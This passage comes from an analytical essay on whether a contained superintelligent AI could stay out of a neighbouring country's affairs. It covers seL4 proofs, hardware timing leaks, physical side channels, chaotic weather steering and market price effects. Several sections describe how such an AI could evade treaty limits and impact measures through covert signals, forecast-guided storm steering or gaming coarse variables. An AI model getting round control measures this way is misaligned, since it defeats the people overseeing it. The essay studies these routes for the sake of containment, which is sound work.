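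The proof reveals little about timing, because its model includes a timer that ends each slice but no finer clock. Murray and colleagues knew that this left a gap. The kernel ignores the timer while it carries out a request, so a partition that makes a request just before its slice ends can delay the next partition. They also described a storage channel that the proof could miss. If somebody adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small stores for data) and forgets to have the kernel clear them, one partition could leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because the model doesn't contain those registers.

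The proof also assumes that every partition may know the schedule, and therefore know that other partitions exist. So even this result, one of the strongest on noninterference for a real system, is not meant to rule out presence effects.

### Time protection

Most of the timing channels that the seL4 proof leaves out come from features that make processors fast. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. When one program runs, it pushes another's data out of the cache, and the other program is slower when it resumes. Programmers rely on a description of the processor that specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes, so a program can follow that description perfectly and still leak information through timing.

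Ge and colleagues proposed a defence called time protection, which has three parts:

1. Partition what can be partitioned. The larger caches have room for each program to have its own section.
2. Reset the rest. The smallest caches, and the circuits that predict what a program will do next, have to serve every program in turn, so the operating system wipes them at each switch.
3. Pad to the worst case. Wiping takes longer when the last program has left more to clear up, so the operating system always waits for the longest time that the switch could take. Otherwise the length of the wait would itself be a signal.

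Whether an operating system can do all this depends on the hardware. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Rob Sison, who works on the seL4 proofs at UNSW Sydney, reports that time protection was measurably effective on processors that supported it, but that the mainstream chips the group tested had internal state that no instruction could wipe. Engineers at ETH Zurich have since given an open-source processor an instruction that wipes everything in the core and then waits for a set time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that this instruction closed every known channel of this type on that processor and required only 0.4% more silicon.

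Proving that time protection works is hard because manufacturers don't publish exactly how their processors behave. Buckley and colleagues avoid reasoning about time by listing every memory address that a program might touch, erring on the side of too many, and requiring all of them to lie within that program's own partition. The program then leaves no trace in another program's partition, whatever order it uses the addresses in. Their argument assumes a single processor core that runs one program at a time, and hardware that wipes and waits correctly. It doesn't cover connections shared between cores, or physical channels such as heat, sound and power consumption.

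The proof for seL4 was incomplete in September 2026. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) described work in progress on the abstract model and on the steps linking it to the code, and the proof for the C code was unfinished. The team had to rethink an earlier approach because it had broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places.

Sison also described a leak in one-way communication. One program writes to shared memory and another only reads it, so information should flow only from writer to reader. But reading changes what is in the cache, and the writer can detect this later by timing its own access. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes the channel but takes roughly 19% to 34% more time per page of memory. The AI could leak information to the country in the same way. If it spent its nights reading the national archive's website, the archive would not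 change, but the site might be slower for everyone else.

### Leaks in current processors

Processors in everyday use still leak data, despite years of repairs. Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, exploits the way processors guess what a program will do next. In August 2026 two researchers at MIT presented a new variant called TONTOU. It read protected memory on an AMD processor at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, according to Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that AMD and Intel confirmed the behaviour. AMD released a fix, while Intel told the researchers it planned no further defences because a real attack would depend on too many conditions, according to Digital Trends.

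Another variant followed in September. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack that leaked 8 bytes per second from a machine with an Intel processor. The hardware manufacturers replied that software should apply existing defences, and the Linux developers and Oracle have released fixes. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that all the Intel, AMD and Arm processors tested were vulnerable, and that Mozilla is concentrating instead on keeping websites apart in its browser. A variant found a year earlier, which had a low-overhead fix, leaked 32 bytes per second, as Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reported.

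These attacks require the attacker's code to run on the victim's machine, so they are evidence about sharing a processor, not about living next to a data centre. They also show how hard it is to remove channels from a system built for speed, even when large companies have strong reasons to try. The ETH Zurich processor suggests that the difficulty comes more from the design than from computing itself. Power grids and shipping lanes are more like the commercial processors, because engineers designed them for efficiency and probably never considered what one user might learn about another.

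### Grids, spectrum, orbits and services

A description of how two sides share electricity can seem complete and still miss a leak. Suppose the country and the plateau build the full 20 gigawatts, so that neither can ever run short. A contract that lists only how much power each side receives would show no influence. But on a shared alternating-current grid, all the generators turn in step, and when the AI switches on a large furnace, they all slow down slightly until the power stations catch up. Anyone in the country with a wall socket and an accurate clock could detect the slowdown. To close that channel, the two sides would need separate grids with no alternating-current connection between them.

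Radio is easier to divide. Proctor and Neumann proposed giving each security level its own frequency band on a shared cable, with equipment that could tune only to the right one. A treaty could likewise divide the airwaves so that the AI's transmissions never slowed the country's telephones. But people could still tune a receiver to the AI's band and note when it is busy. Encryption would hide the content of the AI's messages but not the amount of traffic. Separate bands therefore prevent interference in the everyday sense but don't meet the strict definition.

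A treaty could also reserve different altitudes for the AI's satellites and the country's, so that in normal operation the country's satellites would never have to dodge the AI's. But if two of the AI's satellites collided, some of the debris would end up at other altitudes. The time-protection proof requires everything a program touches to stay inside that program's partition, and no treaty can guarantee that debris will stay at the altitudes reserved for the AI.

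Computing is the easiest case, since the AI and the country can use separate machines, as Proctor and Neumann recommended. But machines in the same building would still share a power supply and a cooling system, which are physical channels that the time-protection proofs don't cover.

The hardest case may be a service that the AI itself provides. Suppose the promise makes an exception for hospital scans, which the AI reads on request. Most scans take two seconds, but they take longer when the AI is busy, so the hospital can tell how busy it is. Padding would mean sending every result after, say, exactly 60 seconds, which works only if no scan takes longer. Engineers can calculate a worst-case running time for a small kernel, but an AI that can choose to think for longer doesn't have one unless somebody sets a time limit. If the hospital gets a blank result whenever the AI runs out of time,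 the AI can signal by choosing which results to leave blank, so padding has replaced a timing channel with a storage channel.

Fixed shares also have an effect that a test for signals can't detect. If a treaty reserves half the radio spectrum for the AI, the country's telephones work equally well whether the AI transmits all day or never. But without the AI, the country would have had the whole spectrum, so the loss of half is a presence effect. Dynamic sharing would give the country much of that capacity back on days when the AI transmits little, but it would also reveal which days those were.

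## Signals through visible and physical changes in the environment

Even if the AI and the country divided every cable, power line and radio band between them, they would still share the sky, the river and the air. The AI can influence people through these in two ways. People may see what it builds, such as lights on the plateau or structures in orbit, and change their behavior. Or a change may affect them physically without their noticing, as when heat from the plateau alters the path of a storm.

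### What people could see

Astronomers who search for alien civilisations have worked out how far away various visible traces of technology, which they call technosignatures, could be seen. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away today's Earth would be detectable with telescopes that exist or are in development. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away.

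| What an observer would detect | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| The International Space Station crossing the Sun | 1.3 AU |
| The extra warmth of Hong Kong | 30 AU |
| City lights | 2,300 AU |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 light years |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 light years |

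The list leaves out anything that humans haven't built, such as a swarm of solar collectors around a star.

These distances matter less for the country next door than the law behind them. Radio waves and light spread out as they travel, so the power that reaches each square metre, F, falls with the square of the distance, d:

F = P / (4πd²)

Mobile networks give out about 4 gigawatts in all. At 4 light years, or 3.8 × 10¹⁶ metres, that leaves about 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre, which is just enough for the telescope to detect in an hour. If the country put the same telescope 100 kilometres from the plateau, the weakest source it could detect in the same radio band would have a power of

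P = 4π × (10⁵)² × 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts

A mobile phone transmits over a trillion times as much power. Hills would block some of the signal and other transmitters would interfere with it, but an AI on the same planet is unlikely to escape detection by keeping its emissions weak. It would have to cut them by three quarters just to halve the distance at which they can be detected.

Heat is especially hard to hide, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Sheikh and colleagues took an estimate that Hong Kong can be 10.5 °C warmer than its surroundings, and found that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect the city from about the distance of Neptune. The telescope would have to see the planet as a disc, because when the whole planet is a single dot, natural variation in its infrared glow is 50 times as large as the variation caused by all its cities. The country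 could easily detect the plateau's heat with its own satellites, and could estimate the AI's power use from the temperature there.

If that warmth changes from night to night, people can infer something about the AI's workload. If they can distinguish 16 levels of warmth, each night's reading could carry up to 4 bits. The AI could close this channel by using the same amount of power every night, whether or not it had work to do, which is the kind of masking Lampson recommended.

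A structure that never changes conveys most of its information when people first see it. They learn from a ring of collectors in orbit, for example, that the AI was able to build it and chose to. After that, they learn nothing new from the ring unless they think the AI might have altered it, in which case the lack of change is also informative. The ring fails the purge test in both cases, like the steadily warmed river.

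Changes over time can reveal intentions too, though not reliably. Sheikh and colleagues considered what aliens might conclude about humans. The ozone layer's damage and later recovery would suggest that somebody had noticed the problem and responded. But the rapid rise in industrial gases could look like reckless growth or a deliberate attempt to remake the planet. People watching the plateau could likewise measure a change precisely and be wrong about the reason.

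Some structures would affect people by both routes. Suppose the AI's collectors block 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The dimming would be invisible to the naked eye but easy to measure with instruments. The temperature at which a planet radiates heat varies with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs, so it would fall by about 0.25%, or roughly 0.6 °C for the Earth, before any knock-on effects on ice and cloud. Growing seasons would be shorter, even for farmers who had never heard of the collectors.

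### How small disturbances grow

Far smaller changes can also have physical effects. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, very far from the Earth, would soon make the paths of the molecules in a gas impossible to predict. Later versions of the argument put the gram at the star Sirius, 8.6 light years away.

Moving the gram changes its gravitational pull on the gas slightly. Only the difference in this change between neighbouring molecules matters, because a change that was the same for every molecule wouldn't alter any collisions. By a rough calculation, that difference shifts their relative positions by about 10⁻¹¹⁰ metres before they next collide. But a molecule that hits another at a slightly different point leaves at a slightly different angle, and it then travels hundreds of times its radius before the next collision. Each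 collision therefore multiplies the shift by about 300. After about 40 collisions, which take about six billionths of a second in ordinary air, the shift is as large as a molecule, and collisions that would have happened no longer do.

*Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) extends the argument to a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. Uncertainty about the electron's position makes the direction of a molecule on Earth completely uncertain after about 50 collisions.

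In a sealed jar none of this would matter to anyone, because the pressure and temperature depend on averages over huge numbers of molecules. In the atmosphere, however, a disturbance can keep growing until it changes a whole storm. If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the time an error takes to grow from a size δ to a size Δ is

t = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

Suppose that errors double every two days, so that λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. Growth by a factor of 10¹², say from a millionth of a metre to a thousand kilometres, takes

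t = ln(10¹²) / 0.35 ≈ 80 days

or about 40 doublings. Because of the logarithm, care on the AI's part achieves very little. If it made the original disturbance a thousand times smaller, the effect would arrive only 20 days later.

Real weather becomes unpredictable sooner than this. A doubling time of two days is reasonable for large weather systems, but errors in gusts and individual clouds double in minutes or hours and then spread to the larger systems. According to *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, a large-scale weather pattern becomes uncertain a couple of weeks after the molecules are disturbed. So almost anything the AI does outdoors will change which storms reach the country a few weeks later, as will every passing lorry and bird.

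### When noise becomes steering

Whether the country should worry about this depends on how well the AI can predict the result. Suppose a hurricane is approaching the country's main port, and its path is so finely balanced that opening a cooling vent on the plateau would decide whether it hits. Opening the vent could either save the port or flood it, depending on details of the atmosphere. If the AI can't work out which, the port has an even chance of flooding whatever the AI does. If it can, the AI decides whether the port floods, even though the vent releases the same heat in both cases.

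Clarkson and Schneider's two-bit example has the same structure. Here the atmosphere supplies the trusted bit, and an AI that forecasts well knows that bit before choosing its own.

Most forecasters would be somewhere in between. If the AI's forecast is right with probability *q*, it gets the result it wants with probability *q*, and the vent can carry

C = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

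bits per storm. That is 0 bits if *q* is 50%, about 0.03 if it is 60%, and about 0.53 if it is 90%. The capacity rises without any change in the physical leak, so a treaty that limited only the plateau's heat could permit harmless noise one year and steering the next, after the AI had improved its weather model.

An AI that got the outcome it wanted 60% of the time could spare the port from 12 storms out of 20 on average, compared with 10 by chance. People might not notice the difference, because the port would escape 12 or more by chance alone about a quarter of the time.

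### Experiments in steering the weather

Meteorologists have begun to study this kind of steering in simulations, mostly in the hope of preventing disasters. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) introduced a method in which one simulation stands in for nature. The controller receives only noisy measurements of that simulation, makes forecasts from them and chooses small pushes, which the experimenters apply to the simulation. They used a 1963 model by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, in which three variables together trace a shape like a butterfly. The system circles one wing for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. The controller's task was to keep it in one wing.

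It ran three forecasts at a time. If any of them predicted a switch, it worked out its pushes from the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't. Random pushes didn't work. With well-chosen pushes less than 4% as large as the typical measurement error, the system stayed in one wing in 39 runs out of 40, each lasting about 100 circuits. Pushes less than half that size worked in only 2 runs, and pushes ten times larger worked in 21. The forecasts also had to look at least two and a half circuits ahead. In the same model, *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found that a controller that looks less far ahead needs larger pushes, because each push has less time to grow.

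Miyoshi and Sun's controller repeatedly made a short forecast, pushed the system, measured the result and corrected itself, so it never had to predict a whole run. An AI could do the same and wouldn't have to know 80 days ahead what a vent would do. In *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, Miyoshi (2026) treats control as the reverse of forecasting, because a controller pulls nature towards a model, while forecasters use measurements to pull a model towards nature.

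Later experiments used richer models. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) avoided extreme events in a larger system that the controller could observe only in part. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) used a realistic model of the atmosphere containing an idealised tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller removed water vapour from the air near the sea, about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in every version of the experiment except the one that allowed the fewest interventions. The area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean had needed about 100,000. But removing that much vapour was equivalent to cutting evaporation in the treated area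 by 25% to 50%.

The largest reported effects come from simulations in Aurora, an AI weather model. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the places where the winds that steered Hurricane Sandy in 2012 were most sensitive to small changes. Perturbations there, six days before landfall, moved the storm's simulated track by 323 kilometres, while random perturbations with the same energy moved it by 98 kilometres on average. Perturbations over the North Pacific one day before the storm turned moved it by 617 kilometres. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) report that the same approach made the simulated 2021 Texas freeze about 10 °C less severe, but reduced the moisture carried by a Pacific storm system by only about 5%.

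These results are weaker evidence of control than the distances suggest. Sawada and colleagues criticised earlier work for comparing a simulation that has been pushed with one that hasn't, because this assumes that the controller can predict the unpushed weather perfectly. The Aurora experiments make the same kind of comparison, so they show that the storm's track was sensitive, but not that somebody with imperfect measurements could have sent it to a chosen place. Sawada's controller did work from imperfect measurements, but it used the same model that simulated the "real" weather, and it received wind, temperature and humidity readings every hour at 10-kilometre intervals.

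Nobody can yet produce these pushes either. The pushes in Aurora warmed patches of air by roughly 7 to 10 °C, and Huang's team acknowledges that the push needed to move Hurricane Sandy is beyond current engineering. The American Project Stormfury tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, but the results were inconclusive.

A superintelligence with its own satellites and power stations might overcome several of these obstacles. It could measure the atmosphere more densely, model it better and release heat where it chose. Errors in gusts and clouds would still limit how far ahead it could forecast, but the experiments suggest that repeated short forecasts may be enough.

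### Ignoring noise without ignoring steering

If almost every action eventually changes the weather, a workable rule against influence has to ignore most of those changes. The infiltration measure can't, because it is defined on the exact state of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact penalty does so by coarse-graining, or treating two possible worlds as the same if they agree on every variable in a long list, however differently their atoms are arranged. The list could include the whole country's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but not the AI's own use, which would always reveal that the AI was on.

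This method handles the vent correctly. If the AI can't predict the hurricane, the probability of a flooded port is the same whatever it does, so it incurs no penalty. If it can predict the hurricane and sends it to the port, the probability and the penalty both jump. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI's difficulty in predicting chaotic events helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But the AI calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so the method relies on the AI calculating it honestly.

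Coarse variables can also fail to reveal that the AI is steering events. If the list includes each district's monthly rainfall but not its daily rainfall, the AI could move a downpour from a Wednesday to polling day, keeping some voters at home without changing any monthly total. Adding variables makes this harder, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. But Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it liked. They meant the measure to stop the AI before it gained that control.

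Someone has to choose which variables to measure according to what people care about, because more physical detail isn't enough by itself. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. An AI that wanted to steer events would also have an incentive to find any variables that had been left out.

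Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a test that needs no list. It measures impact by how much evidence an ideal observer in the future would need to tell whether anyone had turned the AI on. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace would count as having had very little impact. The test treats the question as settled when the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. But if the AI guarantees a flood that had an even chance of happening anyway, the flood favours "on" by only two to one, so flooding the port would not be enough to settle the question.

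### Where influence cannot reach

Physics rules out some influence completely. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that light from it could reach, a region called its future light cone. If somebody moved Borel's gram at Sirius today, it could not affect anything on Earth for 8.6 years. Sheikh and colleagues note that Earth's radar signals haven't yet travelled anywhere near the 12,000 light years at which a telescope could detect them. Those signals cannot yet affect anyone living that far away.

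This freedom usually ends when the light arrives. It is permanent only between regions so far apart that the expansion of space prevents light from ever crossing the gap. On current measurements, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away. Light covers the Earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometres in 43 thousandths of a second, so its travel time guarantees the country no more than that much isolation from anything the AI does.

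## Effects on human prices and markets

If the AI buys copper on the world market, every other buyer pays more, including builders who have never dealt with the AI. By contrast, its traffic on a shared cable slows only the people who use that cable.

How much the price rises depends on how easily mines can produce more and how easily other buyers can manage with less. Economists measure both as elasticities. The elasticity of supply, εs, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, εd, is the percentage by which purchases change after the same price rise, and it is negative because people buy less.

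Suppose the AI starts buying a quantity ΔQ in a market that used to produce Q. The copper has to come from extra mining or from buyers who give some up. A price rise of ΔP/P increases mining by εs × Q × ΔP/P and frees |εd| × Q × ΔP/P from other buyers. Setting the total equal to ΔQ and rearranging gives

ΔP/P ≈ (ΔQ/Q) / (εs + |εd|)

If the AI buys 5% of output and the elasticities of supply and demand are 0.2 and 0.3 (ignoring the minus sign on demand), the price rises by about 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. Mines then produce 2% more copper and other buyers use 3% less. The formula works only for small changes. Elasticities also grow over time, since a new mine takes years to open. If both eventually reached 1, the same purchases would raise the price by only 2.5%.

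### What an informed trader's orders reveal

An AI might also trade because it knows something that other traders don't, and its orders would then reveal part of what it knows. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market with three kinds of trader. An insider knows an asset's eventual value, v. Noise traders, such as a pension fund that needs cash, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to v. Market makers set the price, but they see only the total order, y, so they can't tell who placed which part of it. Everyone except the insider expects the asset to be worth p₀, with a standard deviation of σv. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of σu.

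In the version with a single round of trading, the market makers raise the price in proportion to the total order:

p = p₀ + λy

Here λ is the price increase for each unit ordered. An insider who orders x units expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

Competition forces the market makers to set the price at their best estimate of v, given y. If v and the noise follow bell curves, λ must then equal the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

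λ = (σv² / 2λ) / (σv² / 4λ² + σu²)

The solution, which *Informed Trading model with quantum walks* (2026) derives in the same way, is

λ = σv / (2σu)

Suppose σv is $200 per tonne of copper and σu is 10,000 tonnes. Then λ is 1 cent per tonne for each tonne ordered. If the AI predicts that a big mine will flood, and so knows copper is worth $300 more than everyone else thinks, it orders 15,000 tonnes. This raises the price by $150 on average, half the difference. The AI could keep its forecast secret by ordering nothing, but then it would earn nothing. To make a profit, it has to buy more when v is higher, and the market makers take that pattern into account.

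The lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information* show that the price always removes half of the variance in v. For normal distributions, that amounts to ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits per round, however many noise traders there are. Adding random vetoes weakened the covert channel in Moskowitz and Kang's database, but extra noise in Kyle's market doesn't reduce what the price reveals, because the insider has better cover and places larger orders.

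The insider also earns more. Averaging the profit formula in *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) gives an expected profit of σvσu/2, or $1 million per round in the copper example. The market makers break even, so this profit comes from the noise traders, including a pension fund that may never have heard of the mine or thought about the AI.

### The square-root law

In Kyle's model, an order that is ten times larger moves the price ten times as far. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) considers the model a good starting point but finds that it doesn't predict impact realistically. In real financial markets, the average impact of a large order follows a square root:

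I = Yσ √(Q/V)

Q is the total size of the order, which traders usually split into many small pieces. V is the market's total daily trading volume, σ is the typical size of a daily price move, and Y is a constant close to 1.

The most thorough test is by Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, who used eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 sets of data on liquid shares, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for a small bias in the method. The average value of Y was 0.842. For a share that typically moves 2% in a day, an order for 1% of the daily volume therefore raises the price by about

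0.842 × 2% × √0.01 ≈ 0.17%

and an order for 10% raises it by about 0.53%. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root also fitted trading in Apple shares much better than a straight line did. His evidence is weaker, because he had to guess from anonymous records which trades belonged to the same order.

The AI couldn't hide its impact by trading slowly. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) reports that an order moves the price by about the same amount whether the trader makes up 0.1% or 1% of the market's trading during the order. The square-root law typically holds for orders up to about a tenth of the daily volume.

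Researchers still disagree about what causes the square-root law. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, defines impact as the difference between actual returns and what returns would have been without the trader, much as the test for presence effects compares worlds with and without the AI. He derives the law by assuming that returns would be unpredictable in both cases. He also finds that impact becomes closer to proportional to the order when the trader has strong information, as in Kyle's model. Bouchaud and colleagues object that an anonymous market would have to work out which trades came from the same trader, which they find implausible. They suspect that the law arises from the volumes that buyers and sellers have to match.

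This kind of impact fades once the trading stops, but the 10% rise in the price of copper lasts for as long as the AI keeps using copper and nobody opens new mines.

### Who gains and who loses

In economics, a pecuniary externality is an effect that reaches other people only through prices. Suppose the world produces 1 million tonnes of copper a year at $10,000 a tonne, and then the AI's purchases raise the price to $11,000. Other buyers lose about $985 million a year, and the mine owners gain about $1.01 billion. The owners gain $25 million more than the buyers lose, because the AI also pays the higher price.

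In a competitive market where people can trade every good and insure every risk, price changes like this only redistribute money. Copper still goes to whoever will pay the most for it, and no other arrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. But a country that buys copper and has no mines still loses, because all the gains go abroad.

Real markets don't meet those conditions. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) deals with missing insurance. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a particular event happens, and nobody sells one that pays out if the AI doubles its orders. If builders could buy such a contract from mine owners, the two groups would share the risk. Without it, a sudden price rise can bankrupt a sound building company while the mine owners make money they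 hardly need.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, generalised this point. They separated the part of a price change that nets out from the effects that don't. In the copper example, nearly all of the change nets out. But if banks can't tell sound builders from reckless ones, for example, a jump in costs may lead them to stop lending to both. Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that when information is imperfect, markets are rarely as efficient as they could be, and some tax could almost always make some people better off and nobody worse off.

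### Whether a price change is interference

By the purge test, the AI's purchases interfere with the country, because deleting them from the history would lower the price of copper.

The opposing view is that any buyer is entitled to bid. The copper belongs to the mine owners, and the country's builders never had a right to buy it at last year's price. People don't usually accuse a foreign car maker of interfering in the country when it orders more copper. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the winner of a competitive examination gains at the losers' expense, but that society should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. Protecting the old price would also restrict the mine owners' freedom, since they would have to turn away a customer.

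This argument is persuasive when buyers have roughly similar means, but much weaker when one buyer can outbid everyone else for something they need to live. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that wartime spending in Calcutta helped cause the Bengal famine of 1943 by pushing the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could afford. Other scholars put more weight on a shortage of rice, but with or without a shortage, people can go hungry when others outbid them.

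A sensible promise would therefore treat copper and food differently. Paying slightly more for copper is an ordinary part of sharing a market, but an AI that outbid people for food or heating could harm them as much as a blockade would. Strict noninterference doesn't allow for this distinction because it forbids any effect at all.

### Prices without trade

A superintelligence that refused to trade could still affect prices, because a possible competitor can change prices without selling anything. In 1982 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory of contestable markets. In such a market, even a company with no competitors has to keep its prices low, because a rival could enter quickly, undercut it and leave without losing its investment. The older theory of limit pricing describes a company that sets its price just low enough to make entry unattractive.

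Suppose a company in the country makes a medicine for $40 a dose and charges $100, and the AI could supply it for $60. The company might cut its price to $59 to keep the AI out of the market. Patients would save $41 a dose and the company would lose most of its profit, even though the AI had sold nothing. The price would stay at $59 whatever the AI did during its year, so the cut is a presence effect.

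Few real markets are perfectly contestable, since a new competitor usually spends money it can't recover. But the threat of entry still affects prices. In *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied American air routes where Southwest Airlines already served the airports at both ends but didn't yet fly between them. Other airlines cut their fares significantly before Southwest entered.

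The AI has promised to stay out, so the threat should disappear if everyone believes the promise. If people only partly believe it, some of the effect remains. Likewise, in Kyle's market, market makers who were certain that no insider existed would keep the price at p₀ regardless of orders. If they suspect that the AI is trading, they will keep raising the price by 1 cent per tonne for each tonne ordered. A pension fund that buys 10,000 tonnes will then pay an extra $100 per tonne, even if the AI never places an order.

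### Electricity and memory chips

The closest real case is the demand from AI data centres. It shows how very large purchases affect prices, but it provides little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because the buyers are companies run by people.

Researchers disagree about whether data centres raise or lower electricity prices. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, doubling a US state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity rates by about 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. Companies might build where they expect power to be cheap, so the study used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate the effect of the data centres themselves. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centres follow the cables.

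The simple demand formula doesn't predict a fall because it assumes everyone pays the market price. Household rates also have to cover the fixed costs of power lines and other equipment, and when there is spare capacity, a new customer spreads those costs over more electricity. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints, such as the current backlog of orders for gas turbines, could reverse the effect.

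That may already have happened in PJM, a grid that serves 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in future years. Monitoring Analytics, its independent market monitor, calculated that including data centres in those auctions raised the total cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026 by 10.7%, from $103.40 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour (*Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*, 2026). Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026).

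Some of that demand was only forecast, so people were paying more because of data centres that might never open. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned a review from the consultancy E3, which found no historical evidence that data centres had raised household electricity costs (*New Report Finds No Evidence*, 2026). But the review attributed about half of the recent increase in PJM's auction prices to data centres. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after data centres arrived in a group of US counties.

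*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data-centre projects they had announced, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, with 68% of the increase coming through wholesale prices and the rest through charges for power lines. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather was used.

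These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the favourable ones mostly describe household rates up to 2024, when many grids had spare capacity, while the PJM and Texas figures describe wholesale markets where supply is short or demand is growing very fast. Wiser (2025) was probably right in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* that the effect "could go either way".

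The evidence on memory chips is much clearer. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit was therefore about 4.5 times as high. If the whole change were a movement along one supply curve, the elasticity of supply would be about 0.03. This figure is rough because manufacturers may also have sold a larger share of expensive chips. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that DRAM contract prices will rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, and says that consumer electronics makers are struggling to absorb the cost.

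### Losing economic influence

Prices could also affect how much influence people have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people largely because it needs them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems might then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford even necessities in a rich economy.

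The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that, because of comparative advantage, people would keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Computing time used for a shop's accounts can't be used for something more valuable, so paying a human bookkeeper may still be cheaper. This is a good reason to expect some work to remain, but it doesn't guarantee that wages would cover food and electricity, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise.

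A better reply, suggested by the copper example, is that when the AI bids up the price of something people own, the owners gain more than other people lose. People who owned the land, mines and power stations could therefore grow richer as the AI expanded, if they kept their property and shared the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution might keep people wealthy, but think people would still lose their say over what the economy produces.

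In the plateau case, if the AI buys raw materials but sells no services to the country, people there still do their own work and depend on one another for it, so much of the argument about wages doesn't apply. The argument about land and energy still does.

### Trade rules for an AI

A ban on trade is the simplest rule. It would stop the AI's orders from moving prices, but fear of its entry could still move them. The AI might also take its own copper from deposits people would otherwise have mined. People would also lose the gains from trade, such as the $25 million a year in the copper example.

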